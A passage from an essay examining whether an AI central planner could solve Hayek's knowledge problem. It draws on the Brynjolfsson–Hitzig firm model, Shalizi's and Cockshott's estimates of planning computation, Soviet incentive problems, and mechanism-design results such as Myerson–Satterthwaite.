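That lecture is mainly about undiscovered knowledge. Hayek defines competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Competition would be wasteful if anyone already had the data that economists take as given in their models, just as a race would be pointless if everyone knew who would win. The models start with a list of scarce goods, but in Hayek's view competition has to reveal which things are goods and how scarce they are. Conversable Economist extends this argument to firms, which do not know their costs until they produce,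 and to workers, who do not know which job they prefer until they have jobs to choose from.

In an essay, Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, the portable tape player Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and most of the company opposed the project, but co-founder Akio Morita went ahead. The institute concludes that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

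The story shows that surveys can miss something people want, but it is weaker evidence that only a market could have found it. Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars, so their behaviour already showed signs of what they wanted. He also overruled his colleagues from the top of a large organisation, as a planner might. The market helped because he needed nobody's permission outside Sony, and buyers could then prove him right or wrong. The Walkman is also a success picked with hindsight, and firms have lost money on plenty of products they launched despite discouraging surveys.

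The economist Israel Kirzner pointed out that people may also not think to act on facts they already know. In his story, which the essay retells, a mother with a teething child buys a colourful toy from a travelling salesman for five dollars. The child calms down, and she then sees that the toy is just marbles in a clear plastic container. She had both in her kitchen and could have made it for less than a dollar. Kirzner calls the quality she lacked alertness, and regards it as what entrepreneurs contribute.

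Kirzner's kitchen story gives less reason to doubt an AI planner than the Walkman does. The planner could have thought of the marbles, but it would still have had to find out whether people wanted a Walkman. Cosmos Institute argues that alertness is hard to program because it does not consist of inference from known data. However, everything in the kitchen was already known, and computers are good at searching through combinations of known things once they have a way to recognise a good result. Game-playing programs regularly find moves that no human had considered.

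### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned part of Hayek's argument into a mathematical model of a business with two local managers and a headquarters, for example two café managers and their chain's head office. The managers and head office first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the money the business earns.

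Ownership matters because it affects each party's share, which depends on what that party adds to the business. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig calculate the shares with the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. The three parties could arrive one at a time in six possible orders, and each party receives the average of what its arrival adds across those orders. The managers can work with headquarters but not directly with each other, so in the three orders where a manager arrives before headquarters, she adds only what she can produce alone. In one order she joins headquarters before the other manager has arrived, and in the remaining two she completes the whole business.

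Two numbers describe the technology:

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1.
- α, the local autonomy parameter, is the fraction of her effort's yield that a manager could get from her own café without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an extra hour of effort brings in 60 when a manager works with headquarters and only her own café is involved, and suppose α is 0.2. If she owns the café, the hour raises her share by 60/6 = 10 through the order in which she joins headquarters. It adds another 0.2 × 60/2 = 6 through the orders in which she is on her own, which makes 16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets nothing in the orders where she is on her own. But headquarters now brings both cafés to the partnership, so her hour is worth 60λ there and raises her share by 10λ.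 (The part of her share that comes from completing the whole business is the same in both cases.)

Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if 10λ exceeds 16, or λ exceeds 1.6. In general the condition is

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés. When λ is above the threshold, all three work harder under central ownership, and the business produces a larger surplus. Below the threshold, the managers work less hard than they would as owners, but central ownership can still be better if headquarters' effort matters enough.

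Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge to the model by assuming that a café is useless to anyone who does not know how to run it in that neighbourhood. If managers cannot pass this knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing by bringing a second café to its partnership with the first manager, because the second manager's knowledge is missing, so the multiplier λ no longer affects incentives. An extra hour is now worth 10 to the manager if headquarters owns her café and 16 if she owns it, while headquarters' incentive is the same either way. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is, which is their version of Hayek's conclusion.

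AI favors headquarters by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this happens. Software can read old records and make them available to headquarters. Systems can learn tacit skills by observing skilled workers. Machines can also find patterns that no person could have listed, such as signs of fraud. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

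Transferable knowledge alone does not justify central ownership, because a chain whose cafés have little to do with each other (a small λ) gains little from running them together. Headquarters' own knowledge may also become easier to send to the managers, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note could make local ownership practical where it had not been. In their model, the case for central ownership also depends on how much headquarters can handle at once. With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold for λ is about 2.4 if headquarters can handle only 50 cafés and about 1.2 if it can handle all 100, so more computing power also favours central ownership.

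The model is about firms and does not cover how a planner would learn a society's preferences. It takes the value of what the cafés produce as given, but in a real chain this value comes from what customers pay in a market. The manager's income without headquarters also depends on a market where she could buy flour and sell cakes independently. A chain that misjudges its customers also loses them to competing cafés, whereas an AI planner with authority over every café would not face this competition.

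### What the shops show

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take most of their evidence from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields gave its shops a computer system that prescribed when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, which let headquarters staff follow the sales of each item in each shop. Headquarters, not the shop managers, decided what each shop would stock. Across American retailing, the share of sales and employment held by single-shop businesses fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers had less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and now have over 40 per cent.

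Walmart's system is a good answer to Hayek's complaint about statistics, because headquarters had figures for each item in each shop and did not have to lump different goods and places together. But the wider trends began decades before today's AI and have other possible causes. A large chain can demand lower prices from suppliers and spread its fixed costs over more shops, even if it learns nothing from its managers. Walmart also collected its data from people who chose freely between its shops and others. The only AI experiment Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small shop. The shop made no profit, though they write that one can imagine a future version doing much better. They present all this as consistent with their argument and do not claim that it predicts what more powerful AI will do.

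Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that could keep decisions local. People are still better at some physical tasks and at reading faces, and machine learning tends to fail in rare situations, where data is scarce. Models of consumers work less well for people with unusual tastes. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act before an instruction from Earth can arrive. Even AI systems would meet unforeseen situations and might need authority to deal with them on the spot. Competition and privacy laws can block central control, and people may want a human judge or doctor. They expect the technical limits to shrink as AI improves and to affect less and less of the economy, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that turbulent periods may favour local decisions.

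Karadimas (2023) is more pessimistic about preferences. Economists who advise governments often use standard measures, such as the value of a statistical life, which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Karadimas points out that people's actual preferences do not always match these measures, and argues that much of this local knowledge about what people want stays out of reach even for advanced AI. This is a good reason not to plan from averages, but less clearly a reason to think that a system that dealt with each person individually would do no better.

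### Can a machine learn what nobody can explain?

Cosmos Institute's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig is mostly about tacit knowledge. The institute acknowledges that cars now drive themselves, even though Polanyi wrote that schooling in the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill. But it argues that driving mostly involves seeing things and moving in response, whereas the bank manager interprets a person's intentions within a community she knows. She also takes part in the conversation and will suffer if she gets the loan wrong. The institute says more processing power cannot make up for these differences.

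The example of driving weakens the essay's argument more than the essay acknowledges. Polanyi was right that theory would not be enough, but the engineers instead trained their systems on large amounts of recorded driving. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people cannot explain, but others may still be able to learn it by watching and practising, as apprentices do. Whether lending is different in kind is partly an empirical question. One could give a bank manager and an AI system the same loan applications, let both interview the applicants, and count which borrowers repay.

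A harder argument to answer is the essay's point that somebody has to decide what to record. A bank might keep the transcript and the accounts but leave out the handshake and the pauses, and a system trained on these records inherits that choice. It may then fail to detect when something outside its categories starts to matter. More sensors would reduce the problem without removing it. Prices leave out far more, since 30 a kilo is a single number, but in a market the person who sees that number can combine it with the unrecorded details in front of her. A planner that relied on records alone would not have those details.

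*The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), a statement of aims by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites Hayek and Polanyi and argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". A chef working on a recipe keeps learning from the kitchen, so no database can hold what she knows for long. AI can advance without people in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. The company concludes that elsewhere AI must itself be distributed and keep learning alongside the people who do the work.

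Thinking Machines sells tools for adapting models to local needs, so the conclusion suits its business, but the argument is still reasonable against a single model that developers train in one place and then freeze. An AI planner could instead run a separate copy in every kitchen, each learning from its own chef, which would keep knowledge local while the planner still owned and controlled the ovens. The copies would face the same problem as Hayek's man on the spot, since a copy in one kitchen would need information about how badly other chefs wanted the gas. They would probably use some kind of internal price to get it.

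A central planner also needs people to keep acquiring new knowledge, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation can weaken their incentive to invest in their own skills. If headquarters owns a café and copies whatever its manager learns, she has less reason to learn it. A planner could pay her to keep experimenting, but it would have to judge whether she was trying.

### Could an AI planner run its own experiments?

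Boettke and Candela (2023) focus on undiscovered knowledge in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, arguing that better computing cannot replace the discovery that takes place through market competition. In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, they say that assuming perfect knowledge and unchanging conditions solves the planner's problem by hypothesis, but also removes any need for economic calculation. Following Mises, they add that only profits and losses on privately owned resources can show which of the many workable projects are worth carrying out. The economist Lynne Kiesling quotes another of their passages in *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, and adds that a machine has no stake in the outcome and cannot discover what people care about without human input.

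Kiesling's point is true of any aligned planner, since such a planner is supposed to follow human input. The dispute is over whether that input has to come through markets in which people own the mines and factories. In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood defend planning against Boettke and Candela. They reject the inference that advances in computing make no difference, and argue that the case for planning has already changed as the technology has.

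A planner could run experiments. Suppose it is considering a pocket tape player that would take resources worth 30 to make, and that citizens have incomes to spend as they like. It picks three groups of similar towns at random and offers the player at 20 in the first, 30 in the second and 40 in the third. Out of every 10,000 people, 900 buy it at 20, 500 at 30 and 200 at 40. The planner now knows that 500 people in 10,000 would rather have the player than anything else they could get for 30, which it could not have learnt as reliably from a survey. Economists call a preference inferred from what a person chooses a revealed preference. Because the towns were chosen at random, the evidence is cleaner than what Sony got by putting the Walkman on sale.

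Such a planner might also save some of the cost of discovery. Hayek admits in his 1968 lecture that this cost is considerable, and that an economy could produce more if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire could be entered into one computer. Rival firms often repeat each other's mistakes because none of them publishes its failures, while a planner would need to make each mistake only once.

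But the experiment relies on the figure of 30, which depends on what the plastic, the motors and the labour would be worth elsewhere. Mises's objection applies again here, because the planner would have to calculate these values from everything else it knew about supply and demand. Some choices are also too large to try out in a few towns. For example, nobody can test a railway network by building a third of it, though markets have the same problem.

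The harder part is deciding which ideas to try. If the planner had trusted Sony's surveys, it would have turned Morita down, and he would have had nowhere else to go. In a market, an inventor rejected by one investor can ask another, and some investors back ideas that nearly everyone else considers foolish. A single AI system might judge ideas better than any of these investors and still make all its mistakes in the same direction. *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) goes further and argues that abolishing the market abolishes entrepreneurs, whose initiative neither AI nor careful planning can recreate.

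That seems too strong as a claim about what AI can do. A planner could set aside some resources for ideas it expected to fail. It could also give budgets to rival teams, human or artificial, and renew them according to results. Hayek compares competition with science, which relies on many researchers being free to pursue different hunches and mostly doesn't sell its discoveries. The comparison suggests that discovery needs independence and rivalry more than private ownership. But he points out that a scientific discovery stays true even if it is recognized late, while a commercial opportunity may be gone within months. The teams would therefore need to hire people and buy materials quickly without asking the planner, and the more freedom they had to do so, the more the arrangement would resemble a market.

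Better AI therefore does more to weaken the claim that knowledge is dispersed than to weaken the other two. Sensors and records can bring together much of the knowledge that was scattered in 1945, provided that people have no reason to falsify what they report. The claim that tacit knowledge cannot be transferred is already false for some skills, and whether it holds for others depends on how well machines learn from rare cases and unrecorded details. Undiscovered knowledge still has to be found by trying things, which a planner that only analyses existing data cannot do. A planner could run experiments, but no one has shown that a single authority would keep funding experiments it thought pointless. Hayek conceded that nobody can measure how much of the knowledge available to be discovered competition actually finds, so one can only compare societies. He thought that history had settled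 that comparison in favour of competition, but none of the societies he had in mind had an AI planner.

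## How much must be communicated and calculated

The planner in the tape-player experiment had to know that the plastic, motors and labour were worth 30 in other uses. To calculate figures like this, it needs information from the people who run the factories. Even if they honestly report everything except their tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words, they may have too much to send and the planner may have too much to calculate.

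### Prices inside a plan

A planner tries to get the highest score it can from limited resources. In the simplest mathematical version, linear programming, doubling the output of a product doubles both its value and the resources it uses. According to C4SS, an anarchist think tank, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed the method in 1939 while working on production plans for the plywood industry. The American George Dantzig introduced the simplex method, a procedure for solving such problems, in 1947.

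Suppose a workshop has 12 machine-hours and 8 labour-hours. A unit of product A is worth 5 and takes 2 machine-hours and 1 labour-hour. A unit of product B is worth 4 and takes 1 hour of each. The planner's problem is to

maximise 5A + 4B

subject to 2A + B ≤ 12 and A + B ≤ 8.

If the workshop makes only A, it runs out of machine-hours after 6 units, worth 30. If it makes only B, it runs out of labour after 8 units, worth 32. The best plan is to make 4 units of each, which uses up both resources and is worth 36 in total.

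With one more machine-hour, the workshop could make 5 of A and 3 of B, worth 37. With one more labour-hour, it could make 3 of A and 6 of B, worth 39. An extra machine-hour therefore adds 1 and an extra labour-hour adds 3. These gains, which economists call shadow prices, let the planner judge new ideas without redoing the whole plan. If an engineer suggests a product worth 6 that takes 1 machine-hour and 2 labour-hours, the planner can reject it, because those hours are worth 7 in their present use.

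So a planner that finds the best plan has also found prices, even if nobody trades anything. In a comment on *Red Plenty Coda* (2012), the economist John Quiggin agrees that computing market equilibrium prices is the "dual" of the planning problem, meaning the same problem solved for prices instead of quantities. This answers part of Mises's objection, since production goods can have values in a common unit without a market. But the shadow prices depend on the values of 5 and 4, which the planner still has to obtain.

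The planner must also send out quantities. At the shadow prices, a unit of A uses resources worth exactly 5 and a unit of B uses resources worth exactly 4, so a manager who knew only the prices would have no reason to make 4 units instead of 40.

The best plan is also fragile. If A actually takes 2.1 machine-hours, the workshop needs 12.4 hours and has only 12. *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach* (2026) explains that optimal linear plans generally have this weakness, because they sit right at several limits at once while the data behind them are only estimates. It proposes giving planners a tolerance range for each output. A sensible planner would accept a slightly lower score to leave some slack.

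### The fewest numbers that will do

When Ana sold Ben one loaf of bread for one cloth, two numbers, the price and the quantity, were enough to describe the outcome. Each could check whether they would prefer a different trade at that price. If neither would, the outcome was Pareto efficient, and they could establish this without revealing their whole utility formulas.

With n people and l goods, the corresponding message contains l − 1 prices, because one good serves as money. It also contains l − 1 quantities for each person except the last, whose trade follows from everyone else's. That makes n(l − 1) numbers in total, or 99,000 for 1,000 people and 100 goods.

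Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, proved that no procedure can always reach a Pareto efficient allocation using fewer numbers than a competitive market uses. Their proof covers economies in which people exchange divisible goods, have convex tastes and respond using only what they know about themselves. It also requires technical conditions that rule out tricks such as packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, showed that the result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he finds most appealing, but not under others. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the result to economies with production.

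Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, added that only the competitive process achieves this minimum if nobody may end up worse off than they started. He compared it with a rule that maximises social welfare, defined as the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. This rule needs one more number per person because it does not require each person's trades to balance. In a market, what each person buys must cost as much as what they sell, so the quantity of the last good follows from the others.

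These theorems make Hayek's intuition precise, but they are a weak argument for markets over planners. In the example, the welfare rule needs 100,000 numbers instead of 99,000, which seems a small increase for a better distribution. The theorems also do not depend on who owns the machines. A planning board that announces prices, as Lange proposed, sends the same messages as a market.

The theorems also cover only the numbers needed to check a correct answer, and finding that answer may take many rounds of proposals. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf described a small economy in which prices rise after shortages and fall after surpluses, but cycle and never settle.

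### When goods belong together

The classical results assume that people can divide goods as finely as they like, which is not true of a building plot or a radio licence. Nisan and Segal (2006) studied how to allocate indivisible goods to maximise their total value in money in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*. Assuming everyone answers honestly, they found that any procedure that always succeeds must reveal prices that support the resulting allocation.

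To see why, suppose Ana and Ben both want a painting, and their answers establish that she values it at 70 or more and he values it at 60 or less. She should get it, and at any price between 60 and 70 she would buy it and he would not. If their answers established only that she values it at 50 or more and he values it at 60 or less, her value might be 52 and his 58, so they would not prove that she should get it. Answers that do prove who should get the painting also reveal a price at which that person would get it. The general proof uses the same idea, and *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extends it to many other social goals.

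With several goods, these prices can become very complicated. Suppose Ana needs two neighbouring plots for a concert hall worth 10 to her, and one plot alone is useless. Ben wants either plot for a house worth 7 to him. Ana should get both plots. But if each plot has its own price, each must cost at least 7 to deter Ben, so the pair costs at least 14, which is more than Ana would pay. Supporting prices exist only if the pair can have its own price, say 9, and prices can differ between buyers.

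L items can form 2^L − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion for 30 items. Nisan and Segal proved that, in the worst case, dividing the items efficiently between two people takes as much communication as describing one person's value for every bundle. Accepting a slightly worse result may not help, because even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as a single lot requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

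Some cases are much easier. If the goods are substitutes in a particular sense, one price per item is enough and a procedure can find the prices quickly. If all the items are identical, people can get very close to the best allocation with little communication. Nisan and Segal think that, in general, the only hope is to know in advance what kind of preferences people have.

An AI planner might have an advantage if it could predict that Ana wanted either both plots or neither, because it could then skip most of the other questions. But it would lose the guarantee of a good result if its predictions were wrong, and an auctioneer could use the same AI system.

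### A thousand years for one plan

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates how long the calculation would take. By one count, the Soviet economy of 1983 had 12 million distinct products, down to particular types of ball bearing. Good software could solve a linear programming problem with that many unknowns in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumes it would take only one second.

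But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to count the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places, there are 12 billion unknowns. The best guarantee Shalizi had for the number of steps grew roughly as the number of unknowns to the power of 3.5. A problem 1,000 times larger therefore takes

1,000^3.5 ≈ 30 billion

times as long, and 30 billion seconds is about a thousand years.

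Shalizi considers several ways to shorten the planner's calculation. Accepting a rougher answer shortens it very little, because the number of steps depends on the error only through its logarithm. Calculating just the prices and letting firms choose quantities is no easier, as far as anyone knows. The planner could split the economy into parts and plan each one separately, but the parts all need the same workers. If the planner ignores this, the parts behave much like firms in a market.

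Economies of scale make the calculation harder. Suppose the workshop must spend 4 machine-hours on preparation before it can make any A. It should then make 8 of B and no A, but the planner can only discover this by comparing plans with and without A. With 50 such products, there are about a quadrillion combinations of products to make or leave out. Software can often rule out most of them, but nobody knows a method that is always fast.

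Cockshott's earlier paper, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, gave a much more optimistic estimate. An input-output table shows how much of each product goes into making every other product. For a million products it has a trillion cells, but nearly all are empty, since a product may have only about a hundred direct inputs. A computer can store and process only the filled cells.

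Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and consumers want 95 tonnes of steel. Making 95 tonnes of steel requires 47.5 tonnes of coal, which requires another 4.75 tonnes of steel, so the steel target rises to 99.75 tonnes. Repeating the calculation raises it to 99.99, and the totals soon settle at 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal.

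Cockshott's own method also deals with shortages. It moves resources from industries that are close to or above their targets to industries that are far below them, and repeats this until the improvement becomes small. He estimated that a million products would take 10 to 100 billion steps, or less than a minute on the fastest computers of the time. In simulated economies, the method left some resources unused, so he added random changes to help keep it from getting stuck. He and the economist Allin Cottrell later developed a full proposal for planning in physical units.

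When readers raised Cockshott's work against his estimate, Shalizi (2012) replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that Cockshott's method solved an easier problem. In the workshop, the method would start from a target of 4 units of A and 4 of B, but finding that target was the hard part. The method also assumes one fixed way of making each product. If the workshop could make A by hand or by machine, the better choice would depend on how badly labour and machines were needed for other products, which shadow prices measure.

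Shalizi is right about this, although Cockshott's method does more than add up requirements, since it starts from limited resources and shares them out. A planner could also run the quick calculation repeatedly, raising targets for goods that sold out and lowering them for goods that stayed on the shelves. Shalizi accepts that adding up requirements could be one step in making a plan, but expects that the planner would have to repeat it many times. Neither he nor Cockshott established how many, and this is the main gap in their work on the question.

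### Can a market do the calculation?

A calculation being too hard for a planner doesn't by itself show that we need a market. If equilibrium prices are just as hard to compute, it is not obvious how a market could find them. Since about 2000, computer scientists have studied how hard these prices are to compute. They found fast methods for some kinds of economies, including those where everyone has tastes like Ana's and Ben's. For others, such as economies where people want goods in fixed proportions, they showed that finding an equilibrium is as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast method. The computer scientist Kamal Jain concluded that if your laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either.

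This is a good reply to anyone who compares a struggling planner with a market in perfect equilibrium. But markets can be useful without ever reaching equilibrium, so it does not show that they work badly. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can come close to an equilibrium, and that the number of steps they need grows only as the square of the size of the problem, much more slowly than for any central method he knew of. The outcome depends on who happens to meet whom, so such a market reaches an answer that is easier to find than the one the planner was looking for.

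Cockshott argues that a market is also a slow computer, because each step of its calculation changes what factories produce. That can take months or years, and by then people want something else. A planner can test a million changes on a computer before any factory changes its production. But any firm with a good model of its customers can test its own decisions in the same way.

### Two networks

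Two governments considered national computer networks for planning long before these estimates. In the early 1960s, the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed linking a centre in Moscow with about 200 regional centres and some 20,000 factories and offices. The state statistical agency did not want to lose control of its data, and the finance minister opposed the full project when the Politburo discussed it in 1970. The leadership approved only a reduced version. Ministries then built their own systems, which often could not exchange data. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry between institutions more than the technology.

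In 1971, Salvador Allende's government in Chile brought in the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design Project Cybersyn. State-owned factories sent a few figures by telex to Santiago, where software checked them for unusual changes. Factory managers had a chance to deal with a problem before the system alerted anyone above them. In 1972 the government used the telex network to organise deliveries during a strike by truck owners. The full system was unfinished when a military coup ended the government and the project in September 1973.

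Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, describes Cybersyn as a system that collected data and responded to it but never showed that anyone could find the best plan for a whole economy. Glushkov's network is even weaker evidence on this question, since nobody built it. Both projects stopped for political reasons, so neither is evidence that the calculation was too difficult.

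Soviet researchers who tried to optimise smaller plans often had trouble before the calculation began. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) mentions one who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data.

### What better computers change

Shalizi's thousand years already allows for some progress since 2012, because he assumed one second, which allowed for about a decade of faster computers. But better methods can speed up calculation more than faster computers do. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Computers had become about 1,000 times faster, and the methods about 43,000 times faster.

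Theory has also improved. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that the number of steps needed for linear programming grows only as roughly the 2.38th power of the number of variables. Using this in Shalizi's calculation reduces the thousand years to about five months. The thousand years is therefore a poor guide to what is possible, although the new method is still too cumbersome for a planner to use on real problems of this size.

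Nobody has tested this on a real economy in full detail. According to *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), planning efforts have concentrated on whole sectors and recalculated at most once a year. Fernández Salguero simulated an economy with 150 sectors, where the planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31. But he warns that the design favours the planner. The planner uses a table of what each sector needs, while the market's firms do not, and in one typical run about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm.

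Faster computers would not give a planner the values of 5 and 4. Nobody could write down a value for each of 12 million products in 1,000 places, so a planner would have to infer values from what people chose. A larger computer also doesn't reduce the communication that Nisan and Segal showed is necessary in the worst case, although better predictions may help in ordinary cases.

Shalizi notes that planners can allow for random mistakes in their data, but he sees no good mathematical remedy for people who lie about what their factories can do. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988) showed in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces* that a procedure generally needs larger messages if it has to work when people choose their answers strategically.

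## Why people would report truthfully and work well

Suppose a factory can make 100 tonnes of nails a month and its manager earns a bonus for meeting the planner's target. He has good reason to tell the planner that the factory can make only 80 tonnes, and to request more steel than he needs in case a delivery fails. The planner may then choose the wrong plan even if its calculations are correct, because the figures it was given are false.

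### Targets and rescues in planned economies

Soviet managers behaved much like this. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed people who had left the Soviet Union and described in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) how managers understated what they could make and hoarded materials. Ministries expected this and raised each target above the previous year's output, a practice economists call the ratchet. A manager who produced 100 tonnes against a target of 80 would get a harder target the next year, so he had a reason to stop at 82.

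The Soviet government introduced a better bonus in the early 1970s, which the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1976. The manager proposes his own target. Suppose he earns 2 for each tonne of the target and 1 for each tonne he makes above it, and loses 3 for each tonne he falls short. If he can make 100 tonnes, a target of 80 earns him 160 + 20 = 180, and a target of 120 earns him 240 − 60 = 180. An honest target of 100 earns him 200. Economists call a procedure incentive compatible if reporting the truth is each person's best strategy, and this bonus meets that condition for a single year. But if the planner uses this year's answer to set harder terms next year, the manager again has a reason to understate what he can make. To avoid this, the planner would have to promise not to use his answer that way.

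Promises also cause trouble when projects fail. The Hungarian economist János Kornai said in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) that socialist firms had a *soft budget constraint*, because they expected the state to cover their losses with subsidies, easy credit or tax relief. Since overspending would not put them out of business, they asked for almost unlimited supplies.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained in 1995 why a sensible state might keep rescuing such firms. Suppose a bad project costs 100 to start, then needs another 50, and finally yields 80, so it isn't worth starting. Once the 100 has been spent, though, spending 50 more to get 80 is better than closing the project. Managers who foresee the rescue will therefore propose bad projects. A planner that always chooses the best action given what has already been spent will rescue them all, so good intentions and accurate calculation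 don't solve the problem. Market economies have this problem too, since governments rescue large banks, but a small firm whose lenders have lost patience usually closes.

An AI planner might make its threats more believable. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents may be able to read each other's source code, which would allow commitments that people cannot make. A planner could publish code that rules out rescues. It would then have to keep to the rule even when thousands of the workers it exists to serve asked it not to.

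### Small markets are open to manipulation too

People can also gain by lying in a market. When Ana and Ben traded bread for cloth at one cloth per loaf, she ended up with 9 of each and he ended up with 1. Suppose a mediator asks them about their tastes and calculates the competitive equilibrium from their answers. If Ana, who likes to spend half of her wealth on bread, claims that she likes to spend 68 per cent, the calculated price of a loaf doubles to 2 cloths. Ben then gets only half a loaf for the one cloth he trades, and Ana has 9.5 loaves and 9 cloths.

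Leonid Hurwicz, who introduced the idea of incentive compatibility in 1972, proved that a cleverer mediator could not prevent this. In small exchange economies, no procedure can always reach a Pareto efficient allocation, never leave anyone worse off than they started, and also make honesty everyone's best strategy. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, credits Hurwicz with going well beyond Hayek, who had asked how institutions communicate information but not why people would communicate it honestly.

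The temptation to lie fades in a large market. With a thousand Anas and a thousand Bens, one Ana's lie raises the price of bread by less than a tenth of a per cent. She then receives what she claimed to want, about 12.2 loaves and 5.8 cloths, and is worse off than if she had told the truth. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) proved that the most anyone can gain from such lies shrinks to zero as the number of consumers grows. This holds if the economy grows by adding copies of the same set of consumers, as here, or if it meets a condition on how its prices behave.

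Having many consumers does not always ensure truthful reporting. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* describes an economy where a few producers have private information and can influence prices through what their behaviour reveals. For example, a country with millions of households but only three tin mines could still get false signals about tin.

### A piano that stays where it is

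Two people haggling over one object don't have a large market to keep them honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, worked out how much this costs. Suppose Ana owns a piano that Ben might buy. Each knows what it is worth to them, and thinks that any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the other. They ought to trade whenever Ben's value is higher. If d is the amount by which it is higher, the expected gain from all worthwhile trades is

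∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6.

Suppose Ana is selling a piano and Ben wants to buy it. Each writes down a price, and they trade halfway between the two if Ben's is higher. If both were honest, every worthwhile trade would happen. But Ana does better by asking a little more than the piano is worth to her. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, a public guide to the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, explains that the only sales she loses this way would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a higher price on the rest. Ben offers less than his value for the same reason.

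In the best equilibrium, Ana asks ⅔ of her value plus ¼, and Ben offers ⅔ of his value plus 1/12. If the piano is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him, she asks 0.52, he offers 0.48, and the piano stays where it is. They trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least ¼, so the expected gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd from ¼ to 1 = 9/64,

or about 84 per cent of 1/6. Although 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, they are the ones with the least to gain.

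Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better in this example if both people act in their own interest, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. They also proved that full efficiency is impossible under these conditions whenever the two values are independent, vary continuously and have overlapping ranges. Full efficiency can be possible when there are only a few possible values. For example, if the piano is worth 1 or 4 to Ana and 0 or 3 to Ben, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes private information as a fundamental transaction cost, meaning a cost of making a deal.

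The loss shrinks very quickly as the number of traders grows. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) calculates the loss for the same range of values and compares the best possible procedure with a fixed price, where a random draw decides who misses out if supply and demand differ.

| Buyers and sellers | Gains lost under the best procedure | Gains lost under a fixed price |
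|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| 2 of each | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 6 of each | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| 12 of each | 0.2% | 12.6% |

A planner that sets prices and then rations would get results like those in the right-hand column. The left-hand column overstates how well real markets do, because it shows the best procedure, which changes its rules to suit the traders' expectations about each other. Gresik and Satterthwaite say it is hard to imagine an institution that does this. They expected simpler auctions to improve at a similar rate, and later work by Satterthwaite and Steven Williams confirmed this for one type of auction.

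### A flood wall that nobody builds

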